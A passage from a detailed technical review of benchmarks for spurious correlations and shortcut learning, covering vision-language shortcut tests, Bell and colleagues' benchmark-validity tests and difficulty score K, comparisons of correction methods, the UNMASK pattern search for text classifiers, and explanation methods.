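| Qwen-VL-Max | 27.1% | 43.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 28.1% | 35.9% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9% | 24.0% | 75.6% |
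| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 40.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original questions, largely because Yang and colleagues chose 124 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o would have scored zero on them if its answers never varied. It has the lowest score of all 15 models on these questions and the third-highest on ordinary ones. Other models that tend to make the same mistakes will also score below chance.

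The scores therefore do not estimate how often such failures occur in normal use. Dividing 124 by 55,911 would not give that rate either, because each step discarded questions and the search covered only GPT-4o's errors. The benchmark excludes cues that lead a model to the right answer for the wrong reason.

The generated pictures are a fairer test because they are new, but a question stayed in the benchmark only if at least one of three models had done badly on these same pictures. This lowers the scores of those three models in particular. Ordinary questions are also an imperfect baseline because they differ from the selected ones in much more than the cue. Accuracy on the paired pictures without the cue would be a better baseline.

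The scores also give only modest evidence about scale. On the generated pictures, the larger Llama beat the smaller one by 7 points, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL beat the smaller one by 3. The best results came from o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before they answer. On the original questions, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL scored highest, but there were only 124 questions, so it beat the larger one by just two or three answers. Small changes in the test can shift a score by more than that. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues reported 37.9% for Llama 3.2 11B, 12.6 points above the published figure.

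### Warning a model about cues

A warning might be enough to correct a model that detects the right evidence but gives it too little weight. Yang and colleagues tried two instructions on three of the models. In one, they asked the model to think step by step. In the other, they warned it that the picture might contain spurious features and told it to describe them, then answer without using them.

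| Model | Instruction | Original questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1% | 42.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.0% | 48.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | Warning | 41.9% | 58.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | None | 35.5% | 29.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Step by step | 33.1% | 38.2% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Warning | 50.0% | 52.5% | 69.4% |
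| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 37.9% | 41.8% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Step by step | 37.9% | 48.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Warning | 51.6% | 56.9% | 72.2% |

Yang and colleagues describe the benefit of the warning as moderate, but 15 to 23 points on the generated pictures is a lot for one instruction that names no cue. Part of the gain may be an artefact. These questions were chosen because the first answer was wrong, so anything that makes a model change its answer will tend to help. But a model that switched answers indiscriminately would have lost many points on ordinary questions, and none of the three models lost more than two points. Even with the warning, all three got more than 40% of the generated pictures wrong.

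### Training on some cues and testing on others

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues divided the 124 cues into 70% for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing, so they tested the model only on cues it had not trained on. They repeated this with five different splits. The table gives average accuracy on the original questions for the unseen cues, and on ordinary questions.

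| Further training on | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen cues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cues | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original questions with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

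Training on the generated pictures raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on unseen cues from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training on ordinary questions did not help at all, so practice with the question format cannot explain the gain. An improvement on cues absent from training would be valuable because the robust training methods in earlier sections mostly protect against cues that someone has listed or that a network's errors reveal.

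Scores on ordinary questions fell by 14 points for Qwen2.5-VL and almost 17 for Llama. Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovered about half of this loss but reduced the gain. Training on the original questions was the only approach that improved Qwen2.5-VL, by 10 points, without lowering its score on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions and looking at the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy on ordinary questions because shortcuts had been helping them there. But the models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject whichever answer looks most obvious. A model could do well in training this way, because the cue in every generated picture suggests a wrong answer. The shortcut would also work on unseen cues, which Yang and colleagues selected in the same way, but it would fail on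 ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Pictures in which the cue points to the correct answer, such as an umbrella in the rain, would help distinguish the two explanations.

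## Whether shortcut benchmarks measure what they are used for

A benchmark score is useful only if it tracks the property people use it to measure, a condition called construct validity. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds mostly measures how well a network recognizes waterbirds pasted onto land, but researchers use it to decide which training method best protects against spurious cues in general. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that researchers across AI similarly treat a few influential benchmarks as general measures of progress.

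Researchers can't check a benchmark against the true robustness of each method, because no independent record of it exists, but they can check benchmarks against each other. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a paper on collecting evidence about benchmark validity, describes convergent validity, the expectation that two benchmarks testing the same skill should produce correlated rankings of models.

### Benchmarks that disagree

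Benchmarks for spurious correlations often rank training methods differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) measures how strongly the published worst-group accuracies of many training methods correlate between benchmarks. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores on Waterbirds were negatively correlated with those on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and dim light. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on balanced groups, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

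Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the methods' scores were about equally spread out on both, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The disagreement is therefore not explained by one benchmark having become too easy to separate the methods. The benchmarks in WILDS, a separate collection, also disagreed.

Rankings can change even on a single benchmark. When Bell and colleagues ran 22 methods themselves, LISA did best on Waterbirds. LISA blends pairs of training examples that share a label but differ in the cue, or share the cue but differ in label. DFR's fall from first to second-last place may therefore be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the negative correlation because it uses the scores of all the methods.

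### Three requirements

The usual response to conflicting benchmarks is to average them, which makes little sense if they measure different things. Bell and colleagues instead propose three requirements for a valid benchmark and a test for each:

1. **Ordinary training fails.** A network with ordinary training should do much worse on some groups than on others. The test is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
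2. **Methods receive different scores.** A benchmark that gives every method the same score cannot help anyone choose. The test is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Similar benchmarks agree.** A benchmark should agree most with those that pose a similar problem. The test is whether agreement falls as the problems become less alike.

The third test needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use K, the difficulty that the spurious cue adds to the task. K should depend on how often the cue and the label go together, how easily the network can learn the cue, and how easily it can learn the core feature. Mutual information, which CURE used to find topics tied to a label, measures only the first. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the mutual information between the bird labels and the background labels would stay the same, although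 the backgrounds would be useless to a network.

### The difficulty score K

K compares two networks of the same design. One has ordinary training. The other trains on the same examples with weights that make every group count equally:

weight of an example = number of training examples / number in its group

On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4. With these weights the background no longer helps predict the label, so the network has much less reason to use it. K is then the log ratio of the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels of the worst test group:

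K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ordinary network) ]

Suppose the worst group contains three pictures of waterbirds on land, and the networks give the label "waterbird" these probabilities:

| Picture (invented figures) | Ordinary network | Reweighted network |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.21 |

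The ratio is 21 and its natural logarithm is 3.04, or about 1.01 per picture. The published values seem to be averages of this kind. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32, which as an average means the reweighted network typically gave the correct label 3.7 times as much probability as the ordinary one. For CelebA, where K is 2.39, the factor is about 11. If the Waterbirds value were instead the total for all 642 test pictures of waterbirds on land, the two networks would be almost indistinguishable.

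Bell and colleagues checked K on altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. K rose as they strengthened the link between cue and label. On Waterbirds, it fell when they added noise to the background and rose when they added noise to the bird. Replacing reweighting with Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, gave nearly the same values of K, with a correlation of 0.97.

However, K measures how much reweighting helps, so it can miss a harmful cue. If a cue hurt the predictions of both networks equally, K would be zero, as it would for a harmless cue. Reweighting also corrects for rare classes, and waterbirds are only 23% of the Waterbirds training set, so part of that dataset's K may reflect class imbalance rather than backgrounds.

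### Which benchmarks pass

The third test plots a benchmark's correlation with each of the others against the difference in K between the two benchmarks, and fits a straight line. The last column below shows how steeply agreement falls as that difference grows, so a higher number is better. Three of the benchmarks have not been mentioned before. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and its cues are the patient's race and gender. MetaShift has cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and CMNIST has coloured digits.

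| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| CMNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
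| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three tests. Animals vs. Plants and MultiNLI pass the first two and fail the third. Bell and colleagues set no cutoffs, so these verdicts are matters of judgement. A spread across methods of 2.95 points passes, while one of 2.16 fails.

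Bell and colleagues built two of these benchmarks to check their own tests. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, and a simple classifier could not tell which continent a photograph came from, so location should be useless as a shortcut. Accuracy still varied by 6.47 points across the benchmark's groups. Uneven accuracy alone therefore does not show that a classifier is using a spurious cue, and only the third test detected the problem.

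Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. It came out as valid as the original, as it should, but each dataset also makes the other look more valid by providing a comparison with the same K and an almost identical task.

The verdict on MultiNLI is less certain. K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues, who used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, say that values from the two cannot be compared. But only two of the benchmarks are text, so fitting a line for MultiNLI requires comparing it with image benchmarks. Bell and colleagues also stress that they are criticizing MultiNLI's use as a test of spurious correlations, which was not its original purpose.

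### Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark

If K captures what matters, someone with a new data set could calculate its K, find the benchmark with the closest value and use the method that did best there. Bell and colleagues tried this on eight data sets, including Dollar Street, which contains photos of household objects from around the world. They compared it with two simpler policies, always using Group DRO, which had the best average over all the benchmarks, and always using ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the nearest benchmark in brackets.

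| Data set | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on the nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.4% (CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.8% | 74.2% | 74.0% (Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.5% | 88.2% | 88.5% (Waterbirds) |
| CMNIST | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.1% (Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.9% | 80.0% | 72.3% (CMNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.3% | 35.6% | 35.6% (MetaShift) |
| Waterbirds | 84.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% (Citybirds) |
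| Dollar Street | 58.7% | 58.8% | 59.3% (NICO++) |

Bell and colleagues count five wins out of eight for choosing a method by the nearest benchmark. One of the five, on NICO++, is a tie with ReSample, and another uses Citybirds to choose a method for Waterbirds, a very similar data set. Most of the other gains are less than a point, while the loss on MetaShift is nearly eight points. Choosing by the nearest benchmark averages 71.8% over all eight data sets, compared with 71.5% for Group DRO and 72.3% for ReSample. Dropping the invalid benchmarks before averaging seems to help more than matching K.

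### Cues that nobody has labelled

All three tests need group labels. The first two compare accuracy between groups, and K also needs the labels to train the reweighted network. A benchmark can therefore pass all three because of its labelled cue and still contain other cues that nobody has noticed, such as a photographer's signature.

The version of ImageNetBG that Bell and colleagues tested has no background labels, so the methods used the class labels instead. It failed as a benchmark for choosing between methods, but that failure is weak evidence about whether networks use the backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found clear effects when they swapped the backgrounds in the same nine-category photographs.

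Agreement between benchmarks does not show that they measure what they are used for. If Waterbirds and CelebA both miss diffuse cues such as compression traces, they could produce the same ranking of methods, and that ranking could be wrong for those cues.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the group labels in standard benchmark data sets miss some of the spurious correlations present. Ye and colleagues warn that a benchmark with an unbalanced mix of cues can favour models that rely on particular ones.

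Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found two spurious cues by accident. They used SpRAy, a method that groups images by which parts influenced a network's prediction. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, they were looking for colour differences between two hospitals, but SpRAy picked out a black bar that covered part of some images and appeared only in those of healthy tissue. In CelebA, they were looking for gender, but SpRAy often grouped pictures by background colour. They had no labels for either cue, so they could not measure how much harm it did.

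### Tests in which the shortcut still pays

A benchmark can also fail because models that rely on the shortcut still score well on its test data. On many benchmarks that test models under new conditions, such as on photographs from a new source, models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are also more accurate on the new data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and many have taken it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

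Ordinary training often gets the best score on domain generalization benchmarks. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are at fault because their test data do not change the spurious correlations in a way that hurts models relying on them. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the test data in a reliable benchmark must either reverse the link between the spurious cue and the label or make the cue a sufficiently weak signal.

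To see why "sufficiently" matters, suppose one model relies on the background and correctly classifies 97% of matched pictures and 49% of mismatched ones, while a second correctly classifies 90% and 80%.

| Share of matched pictures in the test (invented figures) | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 94.6% | 89.5% |
| 85% | 89.8% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 73.0% | 85.0% |

Lowering the share of matching pictures from 95% to 85% reduces both models' accuracy, but the model with the shortcut still scores higher. The other model scores higher only when fewer than about 82% of the pictures match. A benchmark above that point would therefore rank the shortcut model first, even though it is meant to detect reliance on shortcuts.

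Averages can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. They found such groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. Such a search could also turn up mislabelled examples, since better models would disagree with the wrong labels more often. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that the groups are coherent in content, which makes that explanation less likely.

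### Small changes that reorder the methods

Even on Waterbirds, the ranking of methods can depend on a few training images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained networks on the dataset with and without the 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds. AFR, in the table below, retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first network classified poorly.

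| Method | Worst-group accuracy with mismatched birds | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |

DFR and ordinary training swap places, with DFR falling from first to last. A high score on standard Waterbirds therefore depends partly on the data set, which supplies the mismatched examples that the robust methods need. Roder and Schweighofer's own method, which pastes the birds onto other backgrounds during training, reached about 92% without any mismatched birds, but it requires knowing that the cue is in the background.

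The choice of benchmark matters just as much for large pretrained models. In the same study, a version of CLIP without further training reached 31.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. On *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, it scored between 79.6% and 92.4%, depending on the version of the test. CLIP therefore looks robust on one benchmark about backgrounds and fragile on another. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that it does well on Spawrious because it saw many dogs in training and these breeds have no strong natural link to the backgrounds.

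*SpurLens* (2025), a paper on finding spurious cues in models that handle both images and text, warns that such models may fail on Waterbirds because its cut-and-paste pictures look unnatural. All the models tested still did worse when the background was misleading, so the background probably accounts for some of their errors.

Delzer and Bender provide the most systematic recent evidence of disagreement. They compared five correction methods on nine versions of five data sets, using very little data. Each training set had 800 images, and each rare group had only eight images for training and two for tuning. The exception was Follicles, a small medical data set that they left unchanged. In the symmetric versions, each class had its own value of the cue, which appeared in 98% of its images. In the asymmetric versions, one class was split evenly between cue values, and only the other was tied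 to the cue.

Besides DFR and Group DRO, they tested three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the cue from the network's internal features. RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction. CFKD edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the class has changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data. The table gives the unweighted average of the accuracies on the four groups.

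| Data set and cue | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Squares (asymmetric) | 68.1% | 73.9% | 77.1% | 85.2% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| CelebA smiling, watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| CelebA smiling (asymmetric) | 59.4% | 58.2% | 64.0% | 65.6% | 80.5% | 86.6% |
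| CelebA blond, gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| CelebA blond (asymmetric) | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Camelyon17, hospital colour (symmetric) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17 (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles, size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

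CFKD was best on six of the nine data sets, but on Camelyon17 the five methods rank in exactly opposite orders on the symmetric and asymmetric versions. Both versions use images from the same two hospitals and the same cue, and differ by design only in how the cue is distributed. Some of the gaps between methods are under a point, and each data set had only one starting network, so part of the reversal is probably chance.

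Tuning on two images per rare group makes the results depend even more on chance. A network that classifies only 30% of a group correctly will get both images right 9% of the time. If 20 such networks made independent errors, there would be an 85% chance that at least one got both right. With P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond-hair data, making the correction in the first layer worked best on the tuning images, but making it in the sixth worked best on the test images.

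The study favours CFKD. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. Bender also led the method's development. DFR had to reuse training images that the network it was correcting had mostly memorized, although DFR's developers recommend fresh ones.

The study also shows that human labels are hard to replace. On Squares, where the cue is a light or dark background, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect. But on the symmetric watermark data, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there, and for gender it produced no usable labels. Even the successful labels mostly required a person to pick out the clusters by eye.

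### What simple benchmarks are good for

Despite these problems, there is a good case for simple benchmarks, because the researcher knows what the cue is, can set its strength, and can usually tell why a network failed. *Spawrious* dismisses coloured digits as too simple to reflect real spurious correlations, yet it uses generated pictures so that researchers can control which breed appears in which setting. Bell and colleagues also needed altered versions of Waterbirds to check that K worked.

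Squares shows how much researchers can learn from this control. Each image is a small red square on a plain background, and the label depends only on whether the square is dark or bright. Because only two numbers matter, Delzer and Bender could map the network's answer for every combination of them. In the symmetric version, the ordinary network split the images almost entirely by the background. After Group DRO, it got about half of the rare images right, but the boundary became irregular and the network became less accurate on common images. After CFKD, the boundary was close to the correct one. Photographs of tissue would not allow such a clear diagnosis, and when CFKD failed on Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

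This defence works for conclusions about causes, because a researcher who planted the cue can remove it without changing anything else. Simple benchmarks can also show that a shortcut is possible, that a stronger cue does more damage, or that a method does not work everywhere. A method that does poorly on them may still help elsewhere. DFR, for example, gained one point on symmetric Squares and ten on Follicles.

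Whether a simple benchmark can also pick the best method for real data is less clear, but the figures from Delzer and Bender allow a rough check. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by looking at every pair of methods:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The rank correlation τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Between symmetric Squares and CelebA, τ is 0.8 for three of the four CelebA versions and 1 for the other. Between symmetric Squares and the medical datasets, it is 0.6 for symmetric Camelyon17, 0.2 for Follicles and −0.6 for asymmetric Camelyon17. These values are imprecise because only five methods were ranked, but the ranking on Squares, a toy benchmark, predicted the ranking well for faces and unreliably for medical images.

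It was much worse at predicting how much the methods would help. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC closed 58% of the gap between the uncorrected network and perfect accuracy, and CFKD closed 89%. On the symmetric blond-hair data, where the cue is gender, which involves many facial features, RR-ClArC closed 7% of the gap and CFKD closed 23%.

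## Finding unlisted cues and reporting reliability

All of these benchmarks start with a cue that someone has already named. To find others, a tester can search the training data for patterns that correlate with a label, but must then experiment on the model to prove that it relies on them. UNMASK, the method Ravuru and Srivastava used to compare BERT with RoBERTa, does both for text classifiers and costs about $10 per run.

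### How UNMASK tests a pattern

UNMASK starts with 5,000 training examples, split evenly between the classes. It shows them to GPT-4o in small batches, without their labels, and asks for surface patterns that are irrelevant to the task. GPT-4o has to write each pattern as a rule that a program can check, such as "the two sentences share more than two words". This produced 625 rules from the sentence pairs in MultiNLI. A second model then checked the rules, and 172 were left after UNMASK dropped faulty ones and near-duplicates.

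The next step measures how strongly each rule goes with each label:

odds ratio = odds of the pattern among examples with the label / odds of the pattern among all other examples

For example, 31.6% of contradictions have a negation word in the second sentence. The published figures imply that about 14% of other pairs do. The odds are 0.46 and 0.16, so the odds ratio is about 2.9.

Testing 172 rules against three labels requires 516 tests, and about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. UNMASK corrects for this when it tests the rules on 70% of the examples, then requires each association to appear again in the other 30%. It merges rules that tend to apply to the same examples and keeps the ten with the best scores.

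UNMASK examines the trained model only at this point, starting with a quick screening on examples where the pattern and the correct label disagree. If BERT relies on negation, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when the second sentence contains a negation than when it doesn't. All ten rules passed this screening on both models. Passing doesn't prove that a model relies on the pattern, because sentences with negations may differ from other sentences in other ways that mislead the model.

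The proof comes from counterfactual edits, which GPT-4o writes. A program confirms that the rule no longer applies, and Qwen3-32B, another language model, judges the label of the new text without being told the old one. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. UNMASK then compares the model's predictions:

Δp = average of [p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the label associated with the pattern. UNMASK concludes that the model relies on the pattern if p falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level. A model can meet this standard without changing any answers, for instance if its confidence drops from 95% to 85%.

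In one published edit, GPT-4o changed a pair of sentences that contradict each other about whether temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. It removed "all" from the first sentence and replaced "neither" and "no one" in the second with "cannot" and "unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, and four of the ten rules no longer apply. But "cannot" is also a negation, and the negation rule no longer applies only because its word list omits "cannot". GPT-4o's instructions forbid such substitutions. If BERT responds to negation in general, edits like this one will understate how much it relies on negation.

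### What the edits confirmed

In all three training runs, UNMASK confirmed the same nine of the ten patterns on BERT and the same six on RoBERTa. The table shows the average drop in BERT's probability for the associated label and the number of different examples used to compute it.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Examples | Drop (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
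| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Follows | 3.2 | 188 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all distinct words shared | Follows | 3.1 | 141 | 11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradicts | 5.6 | 152 | 8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
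| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.4 | 75 | 6.7 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolute words, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | 10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

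The ten rules cover three kinds of shortcut: three rules measure word overlap, six involve negations or absolute words, and one compares lengths. UNMASK removes every listed pattern it finds in an example at once, so a single edit can count as evidence for several rules. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the drop is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes alone.

The last row is weak evidence for their claim that a strong correlation in the data need not become a shortcut, although the claim is true in general. "Not shown" would be a fairer verdict than "no". BERT's probability fell by 7.4 points, more than for two of the patterns that UNMASK confirmed, but there were only 27 examples. Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34% at a 5% significance level. At the 1% level that UNMASK uses, the chance is only about 15%. The pattern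 is also nearly a special case of the one in the row above, which BERT did rely on.

Errors in the edits could also produce a drop. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the MultiNLI edits and found that the original label was still correct in 45. If a tenth of the edits changed the label, even a perfect classifier's probability for the old label would fall by about ten points, as much as several effects in the table. However, the five failures were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely". RoBERTa was also tested on the same edits as BERT, and its predictions hardly changed for three of the patterns, which would be odd if the labels had changed.

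The drops for word overlap are harder to interpret. GPT-4o may have to rewrite most of one sentence so that it shares at most two words with the other, which changes much more than the overlap. A useful comparison would be edits that replace as many words but keep the overlap.

### Reliance on a pattern and whether it is spurious

UNMASK also searched two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, for patterns that correlated with sentiment. It found ten in each, all words of praise or criticism such as "excellent" and "terrible". Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test on BERT, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average change in probability was less than one percentage point. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express sentiment, which the classifier is supposed to measure, whereas negation has no necessary connection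 with contradiction.

Their results on CivilComments don't fit that explanation. UNMASK confirmed all ten patterns there on both models. Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, and removing them lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 67 points. Yet insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "terrible" is part of what makes a review negative. A more likely reason for the difference is that a long film review still contains plenty of criticism after losing one word, while a short comment without its insult is much less clearly toxic. The edits test whether a model relies on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

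Most of the other CivilComments patterns were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation. UNMASK recovered six of the eight demographic identities in the data set without any identity labels, missing only "male" and "female". Its rules can serve as group labels, which DFR and the difficulty score K both need. With these groups, DFR's worst-group accuracy for BERT was 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% reported for groups labelled by hand. A simpler search for single words that correlated with toxicity found only insults, and DFR reached 64.8% with those groups.

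### Patterns in preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the search on RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score possible answers from a chatbot. Developers use these scores to train the chatbot. Each benchmark item includes a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

Many surface patterns correlated with whether an answer was preferred or rejected. In the safety questions, the odds ratio for appearing in the preferred answer was 25.5 for apologies and 161 for refusals of prompts about personal information. In the benchmark's Focus section, answers of more than 300 words tended to be the rejected ones, with an odds ratio of 6.4. In mathematics, the preferred answers were much more likely to contain an offer to solve the problem "step by step".

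The paper describes these as known biases of reward models but reports no test of a reward model on them, so it shows only correlations in the data. Some may also be legitimate, since refusing to reveal personal information is often the right answer, and a long answer may be worse because it wanders off the point. The correlations show that a reward model could score well on parts of this benchmark by crude means, such as favouring apologies. To find out whether a particular model does so, a tester would have to edit out the apologies and compare its scores before and after.

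### Cues that cannot be written as a rule

UNMASK can only find cues that a program can check. Ravuru and Srivastava say that this excludes style, topic and other cues that depend on meaning. Of the seven cues that Zhou and colleagues planted in reviews, it could probably find "honestly", its synonyms, and perhaps the lists of countries and cities. It would miss formal language unless a simple marker, such as sentence length, correlated with it. UNMASK tried 95 candidate patterns on one part of RewardBench2 and found none that were significant. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether that part had no patterns or only ones that a rule could not express.

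The search is also likely to miss rare cues. Mulchandani and Kim drew a line through 100 training images, or 0.2% of their data. A cue that rare would appear in about ten of UNMASK's 5,000 examples, and only three of those would be in the part used for replication. The search also depends on which patterns the language model proposes. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o, eight of its ten final patterns matched GPT-4o's. It missed two of GPT-4o's patterns that combined words from both sentences.

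### What explanation methods can find

Explanation methods don't require anyone to write a rule. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, the study with the planted tag, stripe and blur, tested three kinds. Feature attribution highlights the pixels that influenced a prediction. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the tester supplies, and training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The study applied all three to faulty models and sound models. Adding the cue to an image switched the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time in faulty models and less than 10% of the time in sound ones.

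Highlighted pixels produced many false alarms. The researchers scored how closely the highlighting matched the tag alone, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a perfect match). In dog breed classification, one common method scored 0.71 on the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 on the model that ignored it. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could not have determined which model relied on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants to look out for spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

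| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Highlighted pixels | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Explanations made people slightly more cautious about the faulty model, but only those who saw concept-based explanations and had been warned rejected it. Testers can use concept activation only for cues they already suspect, because someone has to supply the concept. Highlighting works only if testers have images containing the cue and recognize it when it is highlighted, which rules out cues such as a blurred background or compression traces.

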